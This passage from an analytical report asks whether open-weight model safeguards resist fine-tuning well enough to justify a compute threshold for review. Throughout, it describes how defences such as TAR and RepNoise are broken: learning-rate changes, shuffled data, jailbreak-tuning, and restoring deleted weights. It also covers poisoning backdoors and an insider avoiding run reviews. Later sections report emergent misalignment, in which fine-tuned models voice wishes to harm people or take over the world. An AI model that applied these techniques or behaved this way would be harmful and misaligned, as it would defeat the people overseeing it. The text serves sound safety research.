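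Filtering hardly changed general ability, whereas TAR lowered it by more than ten points. When the researchers hid the options and compared the probability the model gave each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. With the options shown, they scored nine or ten points above chance. Some of that margin may reflect test-taking skill. Three other models had answered 405 of the 1,273 original questions correctly without seeing the question, and although the researchers removed those, subtler clues may remain. To check whether the filtered model was merely unfamiliar with the format, the researchers also trained it on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Its score rose by two points, as did the unfiltered model's, so the gap between them seems to reflect missing knowledge.

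### The attack on Deep Ignorance

For the attack, O'Brien and colleagues used the "forget" papers that come with WMDP, including some that its developers used to write the questions. They made two passes over this text, for a total of 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps, at a single learning rate. Two runs trained all the weights and two used LoRA. By the usual rule of thumb, one run took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 30 times the compute budget of TAR's attacks.

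The researchers plot accuracy over the course of the attack and report that the filtered models resisted it to the end, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training. They call this "substantial resistance", which doesn't rule out some learning. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text. This is the best result of any safeguard so far for an employee who fine-tunes on customer-service conversations.

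The result from O'Brien and colleagues is weaker evidence about a determined attacker. Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates in their own attacks and counted whichever worked best at each point, while O'Brien and colleagues settled on one. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) later varied the learning rate and found a shorter break time. The unfiltered model also knew relatively little biology. It scored 43% on questions where Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 65%, so the attacker had only eight or nine points to recover. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks would probably work better, and that anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost.

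### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

A filter depends on somebody labelling the dangerous documents correctly, and whatever it misses goes into the model. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to tolerate such mistakes, which is to train on everything but steer the dangerous knowledge into a small part of the network and then delete that part. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads (units that relate the words of a text to one another) and 64 of 4,096 other internal units. Training then treats documents in three ways:

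- On documents labelled dangerous, only the reserved weights change.
- On some of the documents labelled harmless, the reserved weights are set to zero, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- On all other documents, including any dangerous ones that the labels missed, training proceeds normally.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

The unlabelled dangerous documents could change any weight, but they mostly changed the reserved ones, probably because those were already the most useful for that subject. In a model with 64 million weights that was meant to lose its Spanish, 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish taught the remaining weights about as much as one million tokens would have taught an ordinary model. This leak was smaller in larger models, though the largest model in that comparison was still tiny.

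The researchers then trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed biology. To measure durability, they fine-tuned it on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything.

| How the researchers removed biology | Biology tokens needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Filter that drops biology articles | 85 million |
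| Filter that also drops medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

I wouldn't expect stronger support for a data minimum at this scale than these figures. The training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the attacker had to supply roughly two-thirds of what the model had missed.

However, this target was higher than some attackers need, because someone who wants one branch of biology doesn't have to match a fully trained model on all of it. Shilov and colleagues also measured only prediction error, since models this small can't give meaningful answers to questions from the WMDP benchmark.

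Gradient masking has to be in place from the start of training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), researchers added removable parts to a finished model and applied the same masking rule. After they removed those parts, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP, because the rule does not affect knowledge already in the original weights.

### Distilling into a fresh model

Lee and colleagues describe a method for developers who already have a trained model. They first applied an ordinary unlearning method, which suppresses the unwanted ability without erasing it. They then used distillation, which means training a second model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of the first, the teacher. The student started from random weights and acquired the behaviour the teacher still showed, but little of the suppressed ability. In some tests, it relearned that ability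 almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

Starting from random weights takes about as much training as the original model did. To save compute, the researchers also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher:

> θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_teacher + α · β · noise

Here α sets how much of the teacher's weights to replace, and β scales the random noise. At α = 0 the student is identical to the teacher, and at α = β = 1 it is a newly initialized model. Raising α slowed relearning but lengthened the repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the compute, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

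The results were weaker on a realistic model. With Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, the method slowed the relearning of WMDP material but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, and some rival methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a short repair phase, which used only 0.015% as much data as Google's original training.

The next table compares the defender's extra compute with the attacker's. Percentages are shares of the compute needed to train the model once, and the attack figures are estimated with the usual rule of thumb.

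| Method | Defender's extra compute | Attack compute | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance, 6.9 billion weights | 0.6–0.8% | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (about 0.05%) | Model still resistant at the end |
| Gradient masking, 254 million weights | 5–6% | 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (about 5%) | Biology fully relearned |
| Distillation from a damaged copy, 100 million weights | 60–80% | 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP (about 0.8%) | Korean relearned about as slowly as after perfect filtering |

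Only the attack on gradient masking continued until the model recovered the knowledge, so only that row shows how much compute a successful attack takes. The defender and the attacker used about the same amount in that case. Filtering gives the defender the most protection for the compute it uses. This advantage probably increases in larger models, because the compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the compute needed for an attack also grows with the number of weights.

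### Whether there is a minimum amount of data

Let N be the number of weights and D(H) the fewest tokens from which any training method can teach the model what H requires. The argument for a minimum then says that, roughly,

> L(H) ≥ 6 · N · D(H)

This is plausible for an attacker who has to train on text, but nobody has measured D(H). In the Deep Ignorance attack, one recipe failed with 305 million tokens, but better-chosen text could need far fewer. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an attacker trained only on WMDP's 1,273 biosecurity questions and their answers, at 100 tokens each. Ten passes would take about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of the compute used in the failed attack, and the model might well memorise the answers. That would be cheating on the test, but it shows that D(H) depends on what H is. Teaching a model to recite one document takes very little data, but someone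 who already has the document gains little from that. Teaching it to help a novice through unforeseen problems presumably takes much more, and the argument is strongest for this harm.

O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be a bigger obstacle than compute. They report that the WMDP data sets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and suppose that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. They add that the link between the effort put into a data set and its effect in an attack is poorly understood.

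A malicious insider faces a much smaller obstacle. A developer that filters its training data has already separated out the documents an attacker would want. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to publish the documents they filtered out. If the developer uses gradient masking, the insider may not need data at all. Shilov and colleagues suggest keeping two versions of the model, one for trusted users that includes the reserved weights and a public one without them. Copying the deleted weights back into the public version restores the knowledge with practically no compute. The inequality doesn't cover this attack because it applies only to methods that teach the model from text.

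Related knowledge that survives the filter could also lower D(H). In the Wikipedia experiment, which gives a rough measure of this effect, leaving medicine, chemistry and environmental science in the training text reduced the biology needed for relearning from 92 to 85 million tokens, a drop of only 8%. A larger model may learn more from the knowledge that remains. Casper and colleagues point to research in which language models inferred general facts from information scattered across their training data, and ask whether unsafe abilities could emerge from documents that a filter had approved.

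Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so D(H) probably falls as N rises. Bigger models take more compute to corrupt if D(H) falls more slowly than N rises, and less if it falls faster. None of the three studies of missing knowledge measured relearning across a range of model sizes, and their largest model had 6.9 billion weights, about one four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3.

Finally, an attacker can put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Without any fine-tuning, the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding Circuit Breaking prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with the abstracts defeated every defence they tested. They note that a person who can find the right paper may not need the model to read it. Still, if H is "the model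 gives useful help to someone who supplies the documents", missing knowledge sets no minimum on the fine-tuning compute needed.

### Refusal, goals and honesty

Requiring attackers to have a minimum amount of fine-tuning data can only protect safeguards that work by keeping knowledge out of the model. An ordinary model can already comply with a request, and fine-tuning on ten examples is enough to make it do so more often. Those examples contain almost no information, so there is little that filtering could withhold.

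O'Brien and colleagues tested this on two small models that another team had trained, one of them on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. After fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful exchanges, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one, and it was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data, but fails for propensities such as toxicity or following a set of principles. The same reasoning should apply to goals and honesty, because a model that can follow a novel has to represent lies and hidden motives, and a developer can't filter those out of the training data without ruining the model.

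Even for knowledge, filtering has had mixed results. Casper and colleagues conclude that it protects more durably when it removes a whole field of science than when it removes a niche topic, and they cite a test in which it did not work for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. It is also unclear how to filter subjects such as computer security, where attack and defence use much the same knowledge.

Suppose filtering raised L(H) to 10¹⁹ FLOP for biological weapons. About 10¹⁵ FLOP of fine-tuning could still remove the same model's refusals to help with fraud or stalking, so T would have to stay below that. The higher figure could at most justify exempting small fine-tunes from the biology part of the review.

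## Independent tests with other training settings

An attacker can change many settings of a fine-tuning run, such as the order of the training examples, the learning rate or the training software, and still use almost the same compute. A threshold in FLOP therefore has to hold for every combination of these settings, and the developers tried only a few. Other researchers have since attacked the same protected models with different settings.

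### Running the same attacks again

In their 2024 durability study, Qi and colleagues examined TAR and RepNoise, two methods that train a finished model to resist fine-tuning. They chose these methods because both teams of developers had defined the attackers they wanted to stop and said when their defences would fail. They downloaded the developers' released models, a RepNoise version of Llama-2-7b-Chat and a TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that was supposed to lack knowledge of biological weapons. They kept the developers' assumption that an attacker can fine-tune the weights but not edit them in other ways.

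The original RepNoise code fed the harmful examples to the model in a fixed order, so an attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues first kept the same code, data and hyperparameters but shuffled the examples, and ran each attack five times with different random seeds. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as ordinary Llama-2-7b-Chat after the same attack.

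For TAR, the independent tests repeated three of the developers' 1,000-step attacks, again with five seeds each. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions back to about 45%. In the best run of each attack, accuracy rose above 60%, close to the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct before TAR training. The developers' figures were within the range of the five runs, so they were accurate as single results, but they understated what an attacker could achieve by trying again.

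Assuming 256 tokens per example, as in the earlier estimates, each of these runs took between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Five attempts take five times as much, but only the run whose weights the attacker keeps counts under a rule based on the size of the change to the released model.

Next, they replaced each team's own training code with the standard fine-tuning program from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They kept the same hyperparameters, but the programs differed in details such as which parts of the text counted towards the error. The attacks on RepNoise became more successful and more consistent, and the protected model was as vulnerable as the unprotected one. Attacks on TAR also became more stable.

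### Why TAR had seemed to hold

Some attacks on TAR still failed in some runs. To find out why, Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss and the size of the gradients, and both rose sharply in the first few steps. They suspect that the huge gradients caused huge updates, which damaged the model before it could learn anything from the attacker's data. This would fit with TAR's training, which rewards high entropy after a simulated attack.

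If so, an attacker only has to get through the first few steps without large updates. When Qi and colleagues used a learning-rate schedule that kept early updates small, an ordinary precaution in training neural networks, the loss fell smoothly and the attack largely restored the biosecurity score every time. The number of steps and the amount of data stayed the same, so the reliable attack took no more compute than the one that often failed.

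This is a serious problem for a compute threshold, because a poor choice of settings had held attackers back, and a better choice requires knowledge but no extra FLOP. An insider at an AI company probably already has that knowledge.

### Knowledge that was still there

Qi and colleagues also doubted that either defence had removed what it was supposed to remove. They reasoned that a model that has really lost some knowledge should not regain it from training on data that lacks it. They tested RepNoise with two sets of 100 examples that contained no harmful questions or answers. Both sets came from earlier studies in which members of the team had shown that harmless data can weaken safeguards. Training on either set restored much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions.

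For TAR, the independent testers fine-tuned the model on the retain text, the biology that the developers wanted it to keep, and recovered most of its accuracy on the biosecurity questions. Some of the recovery may have come from material in that text that the model was meant to forget, since TAR's developers had found such material in one of their own retain data sets. This makes the result slightly less convincing than the RepNoise result, which can't be explained this way.

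Sometimes the knowledge came back without any fine-tuning. As mentioned earlier, the first version of the TAR model scored at guessing level in the standard question format. In a chat format, its accuracy was above 45% when GPT-4o and human labellers picked out the answers from its free text. The second version, which the developers trained on cleaned data, did not have this weakness.

The previous section's argument for a minimum amount of data therefore does not apply to these models. If a model still has the knowledge but does not show it, an attacker may need very little data, and that data may not have to be about the dangerous subject.

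### Damage to the rest of the model

TAR's developers had measured general ability mainly with MMLU, on which their biosecurity model lost about a fifth of its score. Qi and colleagues used a wider set of tests. The table gives the results, in per cent, for the second version of the model.

| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
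| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests answered) | 4.3 | 18.8 |

The TAR model did so badly at maths and programming because it often produced nonsense. MMLU doesn't measure this, since a model can pick the right letter without being able to write a coherent paragraph. The researchers wrote 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and the model often gave garbled answers to those too.

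This matters for L(H), which only covers attacks that leave the model useful. A model that can hardly do school maths was not very useful before any attack, so few developers would release it, and its resistance is weak evidence of how well models that people want to use would resist.

The last two rows of the table show that TAR training also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests in general, probably because it undid part of the original safety training. Training does not justify a higher threshold if it raises the minimum compute that a fine-tuning attack needs in the biological weapons domain but weakens refusals.

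### Varying the learning rate

In a larger comparison from February 2026, Domenic Rosati and colleagues attacked ten earlier defences, including one of the Deep Ignorance models, at a range of learning rates. Rosati had also led the work on RepNoise, one of the defences tested. The team ran three seeds for each combination of model and learning rate. They stopped a run when WMDP biosecurity accuracy passed 60%, when the model's error on ordinary text rose so much that they considered the model broken, or at 510 steps.

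The table gives the average number of steps to pass 60% for some of the models. The highest learning rate was 30 times the lowest.

| Model | Accuracy before attack | Lowest rate | 5 times lowest | 10 times lowest | 30 times lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 26% | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
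| TAR | 29% | over 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance, strong filter | 41% | no result | no result | over 510 | 126 |

TAR appears very effective at the lowest learning rate, where accuracy rose only from 29% to 31% after 510 steps. At ten times that rate, accuracy passed 60% after about 66 steps, so the successful attack used less than a seventh of the compute of the failed one.

The model without a defence also started below 60% and needed between 10 and 93 steps to reach that level. At the two highest rates, TAR multiplied the number of steps by about three and about seven. This effect is larger than that of RMU or RepNoise, but a factor of seven is small compared with the differences between fine-tunes in an ordinary company.

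Rosati and colleagues also tested refusals by fine-tuning on harmful questions and answers until a classifier judged more than 60% of the model's replies harmful. At the lowest learning rate, only about 10% of the RepNoise model's replies were harmful after some 2,600 steps. At the highest, the model passed 60% after about 63 steps of six examples each, which is about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP at 256 tokens per example. RepNoise's developers had reported that it withstood an attack with roughly 25 times as much compute. Ordinary Llama-3.1-8B took about 40 steps at the same rate, so RepNoise gave very little protection against an attacker who chose that learning rate.

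### Comparing the two tests of Deep Ignorance

Deep Ignorance reported that its filtered models resisted some 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, whereas the independent test gave a figure of 126. The two tests differ in several ways, so the figures do not necessarily contradict each other, and dividing one by the other would be a mistake.

The developers used a single learning rate and about 30,000 tokens per step, and tracked how far accuracy rose. Rosati and colleagues tried more than one learning rate and counted the steps needed to reach a fixed score. If both tests used the same number of tokens per step, 126 steps would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, compared with 1.3 × 10¹⁹ for the original attack, but there is no particular reason to think they did.

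The target was also different. The unfiltered Deep Ignorance model scored only 43% in its developers' tests, so restoring everything the filter had removed would still leave a model well short of 60%. To reach 60%, the attack must have taught the filtered model more than the unfiltered model knew, or made it better at answering this kind of question. The two teams also got different scores for the strongly filtered model before any attack (35% and 41%), which suggests that their questions or scoring differed.

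Comparing models within the table is safer. At ten times the lowest learning rate, the filtered model resisted fine-tuning for 510 steps, while TAR failed after 66. At the highest rate, the filtered model lasted about twice as long as TAR. Filtering therefore still works better than training a finished model to resist, as its developers claimed, but at the highest rate the advantage is much smaller than the factor of more than ten that they reported. The filtered model's resistance also depended heavily on a setting that does not affect compute.

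### Searching for the worst case

Qi and colleagues chose their new settings by studying how a defence worked. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues instead used a program to search for the most harmful settings within the 10% limit on lost ability, which they measured with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The program ran 40 trials for each pairing of the 21 models and nine attacks, or 7,560 in total. The harmfulness score reflects whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

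Six of the nine attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful data, two fine-tuned it on harmless data, and one altered its internal representation of a prompt during use, without changing the weights. A form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful training data with the kind of prompt used to trick chatbots, had the highest score, meaning the most damage, on 14 of the 21 models. The other harmful fine-tunes had average scores between 0.76 and 0.82, compared with 0.84 for this one, so blocking only the strongest attack would help little.

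Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack. TAR did best of the five hardened versions of Llama 3, with a worst-case score 0.12 below the ordinary model's. But before any attack, TAR scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary model. About 0.08 of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The limit on how much ability an attacked model may lose is relative to its own starting score, so an attacked TAR model could pass with about 0.16 on MMLU-Pro. Its harmfulness score may therefore exaggerate how much help it would give a criminal.

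Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models with 8 billion weights, which gave 21 more protected models. None resisted the full set of attacks while staying useful. On two of the models, four of the defences changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks by 0.04 or less. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.1, yet average harmfulness was still 0.70 or more. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

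The team also ran a smaller search of 30 trials on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct (32 and 70 billion weights), and these larger models were no harder to corrupt. After LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, they scored 0.86 and 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight versions under this kind of attack. Each pass over 64 examples of 256 tokens takes about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP on the 70-billion-weight model, so compute rises with model size, but the amount of data apparently does not have to. Neither large model had any special protection, so these results do not show whether a defence would work better at that size.

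TamperBench also leaves out defences that keep knowledge out of the model, such as data filtering. And its search was for the most harmful attacks, while a threshold depends on the least compute needed for a harmful one. An attack that scores 0.74 may use far more compute than one that scores 0.6, and the lower-scoring attack could still be harmful enough for many purposes. So the benchmark shows that the defences fail, but gives only a rough idea of how little compute is needed to defeat them.

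### Several hundred steps

Casper and colleagues, whose review appeared in a journal in March 2026, are the source of the earlier judgement that the best defences hold for only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. They add that ordinary safety training and unlearning consistently fail within dozens of steps. Their large team includes Kyle O'Brien, who led the work on Deep Ignorance, Dan Hendrycks, who worked on TAR, and Peter Henderson, who worked on the re-tests of TAR and RepNoise. The judgement is more credible because people who build defences and people who break them wrote the review together.

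Assuming resistance for several hundred steps is, if anything, generous to TAR, which lasted for 66 to 126 steps in the test by Rosati and colleagues at every learning rate except the lowest. But the compute used in a given number of steps depends on the batch size. For a model with 8 billion weights and examples of 256 tokens, 300 steps take about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP with four examples per step, and about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ with 64. The employee's fine-tune on 3,000 customer-service conversations falls between these, at about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. So even if resistance for several hundred steps were guaranteed, it would be unclear whether a compute threshold based on it could exempt a small, routine fine-tune.

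Casper and colleagues also question whether resistance to more fine-tuning steps would help much, because an attack of thousands of steps may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Reporting durability as a rating

Developers could avoid some of these disputes by reporting results as a rating, like the TL-15 rating for safes that Qi and colleagues offer as a model. For an AI safeguard, the rating might read: "Skilled testers made 40 attempts with each of these nine methods, using at most 10¹⁷ FLOP per attempt, and never raised biosecurity accuracy above 40%."

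A defence deserves such a rating only if it survives the worst run within the stated limits. Qi and colleagues recommend that testers repeat attacks with different seeds and report the worst result, use well-tested attack software, and search all the settings they claim to cover. RepNoise would not have earned even a narrow rating of this kind, because shuffling the data was enough to break it at learning rates its developers had tested.

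A TL-15 safe's 15-minute rating is useful because an alarm can bring a guard before the time is up. Someone attacking a downloaded model at home sets off no alarm and can take as long as they like. An AI company could detect an attack by an insider if it kept a record of every training run and somebody checked it. The company could then use a rating to decide how large an unexplained run it can tolerate, assuming that the insider has no better tools than the testers had. It would have to repeat the tests whenever somebody published a better attack.

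### Reporting durability as a single score

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose a single number instead. They fine-tune a model on dangerous biology for 500 steps and test it every 100 steps. Safety at step t is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. They multiply the two and add up the result over the whole attack:

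> tamper resistance integral = ∫ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt, from t = 0 to the last step

The published scores are all below 1, so they have evidently been divided by the number of steps. As an example, three invented models all start with a safety of 0.75, which corresponds to guessing on WMDP, and a capability of 0.60, so the product of safety and capability starts at 0.45.

- Model A keeps both values until step 400, and its safety then falls to 0.40 by step 500. The product ends at 0.24, and the average over the attack is 0.43.
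- Model B suffers the same fall in safety by step 100 and stays there. The average is 0.26.
- Model C never becomes less safe, but its capability falls to 0.10 by step 100. The average is 0.11.

The score's main advantage is that it distinguishes A from B. A test run only at the end of the attack would give them the same result, although A resisted the attack for much longer. The score also penalises a defence that works by ruining the model.

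TAR came last of the eleven models that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested, scoring 0.145, while Llama 3.1 8B without any defence scored 0.316. TAR's average safety was 0.917, above the 0.75 that guessing would give, which means it answered less accurately than guessing would. It was probably failing to give valid answers, as its average capability of 0.144 also suggests. This agrees with the garbled text that Qi and colleagues saw.

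For a change threshold, though, the score has two serious faults. First, it gives a model credit for every step before it fails, but an attacker cares only about the final weights. Model A has the best score of the three, yet anyone who runs 500 steps gets a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and is otherwise intact. Second, the ranking depends on one learning rate. Dahlgren and Muhamed report that scores changed little when they varied the attack data or halved the batch size, but results from Rosati and colleagues suggest that the learning rate is the setting most likely to change the ranking.

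### What a higher average cost is worth

People who develop defences can reply that this standard is too strict, because a defence can be useful without stopping every attack. Qi and colleagues partly agree. They note that a defence can be valuable if it makes attacks harder on average, even if it doesn't improve security in the worst case, and that protection against accidental damage would also be progress.

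Tamper-resistant training can greatly increase the average number of steps an attack takes. Suppose an ordinary model takes 20 steps to corrupt, while a protected one takes a run of 1,000 steps that succeeds one time in five. An attacker who doesn't know which settings work then needs 5,000 steps on average, 250 times as many. Some amateurs would give up, particularly if they couldn't easily tell whether their settings were bad or the task was impossible.

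Some evidence suggests that defences help against weak attackers. Hossain and colleagues tried an attack limited to 64 steps in which only 2% of the data was harmful, which resembles what might happen if a company fine-tuned on customer data containing a few bad examples. They also searched for the best settings for the defence. With those settings, a method called Booster cut harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, the same defences still allowed harmfulness scores of at least 0.82.

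Rosati and colleagues think that slowing down fine-tuning helps prevent accidents, but that even requiring a substantial training budget deters only attackers with little skill or money. The benefit is also likely to shrink over time. Finding settings that work may take many attempts, but whoever finds them first can publish them, and everyone else then needs only one run.

If attacks take a lot of compute on average, a developer could make better use of that by adding up all of an employee's training runs and requiring a review when the total passes T. Failed attempts would then count, and an insider who had to search for the right settings might reach the limit before finding them. However, many protected models are public, so an insider could practise on one at home until an attack worked reliably, and then need the company's machines only for the final run.

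## Harmful changes that the durability tests do not cover

At best, the tests described so far show that one safeguard, either refusal or missing knowledge, survives fine-tuning. A change threshold also exempts modifications other than fine-tuning, and small fine-tunes that cause harm unrelated to that safeguard.

### Changes made without training

Safeguards that resist fine-tuning can still fail against attacks that involve no fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) defeated TAR and SEAM with such attacks, with success rates from 16% to 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports substantial increases in harmful answers from three open models, one of which had a self-destructive safeguard.

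A change made without training uses no fine-tuning compute, so a rule that counts only fine-tuning compute can never trigger a review of it, however low T is. Kuo and colleagues think the attacks work because the safeguards suppress compliance with harmful requests but leave the harmful knowledge in the model. This fits what Qi and colleagues found when they re-tested TAR.

They propose a defence called ART, which simulates such an attack during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. The table gives attack success rates in per cent from a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

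| Added protection | Fine-tuning attack | Attack without training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6 | 78.0 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

ART lowered the success rate of attacks that involve no training by 34 percentage points but had no effect on fine-tuning attacks. Combining ART with TAR gave some protection against both kinds of attack, but both still often succeeded. ART also made a small Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. A developer can add more defences like this, but each one covers only an attack that somebody has already described.

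### Fine-tuning that changes unrelated conduct

Small fine-tunes can also cause harm that has nothing to do with the safeguard. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions on unrelated subjects, and expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The headline rate of misaligned answers was about 20%, but Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that it came from eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

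*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that Betley and colleagues did not see the wider effect when the answers contained secure code, or when the data presented the insecure code as educational. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion weights.

At 256 tokens per example, one pass over 6,000 examples takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on the Qwen model. The employee's 3,000 customer-service conversations contain almost the same number of tokens, so fine-tuning the same model on them would take the same compute, and no FLOP threshold could cover one run and exempt the other. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tunes of this kind take between 20 and 75 minutes on a single data-centre processor.

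Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while the correct answers did not. Asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones and would be harder to notice in a check of the training data.

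Wang and colleagues repeated these fine-tunes on a version of GPT-4o without the safety training that teaches refusal, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't depend on removing refusals. A model whose refusals survived every attack in the previous section might still become misaligned in this way, and a test of refusals might not detect it.

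The amount of bad data is a poor guide to the damage. When the OpenAI team mixed wrong answers into correct ones, misalignment appeared at 25% wrong answers for health advice but only at 75% for code. At 5%, the misalignment score was zero, though an internal feature that the team associates with a "toxic persona" was already more active. The damage also depends on which bad examples the data contain. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selected 5% of the harmful examples led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while training on a different 5% led to only 20%.

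Schreiber and Goldstein are more optimistic and think the problem can be avoided. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of insecure code in 43 steps, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned with both random seeds, while three others did so with one. The two that did so with both seeds each have more than 200 billion weights, so a developer who tests only small models for this effect could miss it.

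Most of the affected models had learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned more than 90% of the task by step 8, when it still showed no significant misalignment. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, stopping training early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the task performance.

This partly supports a compute threshold because, within a single recipe, less training did less damage. But the last safe step ranged from 8 to 36 depending on the model and seed, and eight steps cover only about 1,000 examples. The data also mattered. All 12 models became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice, and stopping early could not prevent this without losing more than a tenth of the task performance. Some of this misalignment is direct learning, since the test questions about harm overlap with medical safety. For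 GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed about three-quarters of the misalignment from insecure code without reducing the number of operations per step.

An honest developer can use these findings by testing the model at several points during each fine-tune. This means a small safety review of every run, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary. The misalignment is easy to repair once somebody has noticed it. The OpenAI team removed nearly all the measured misalignment with 35 training steps, each on four harmless examples. An insider who wants a misaligned model would instead keep training or choose more damaging examples.

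### Hidden behaviours from a few documents

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many poisoned documents it takes to implant one. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each model's training text, meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

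With 250 documents, though not with 100, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. Processing them took roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a quarter of what the employee's customer-service fine-tune would take on a model of that size.

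These experiments concern pretraining, the first phase in which a model learns from general text, and the results may not hold for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues therefore ran a smaller set of fine-tuning experiments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

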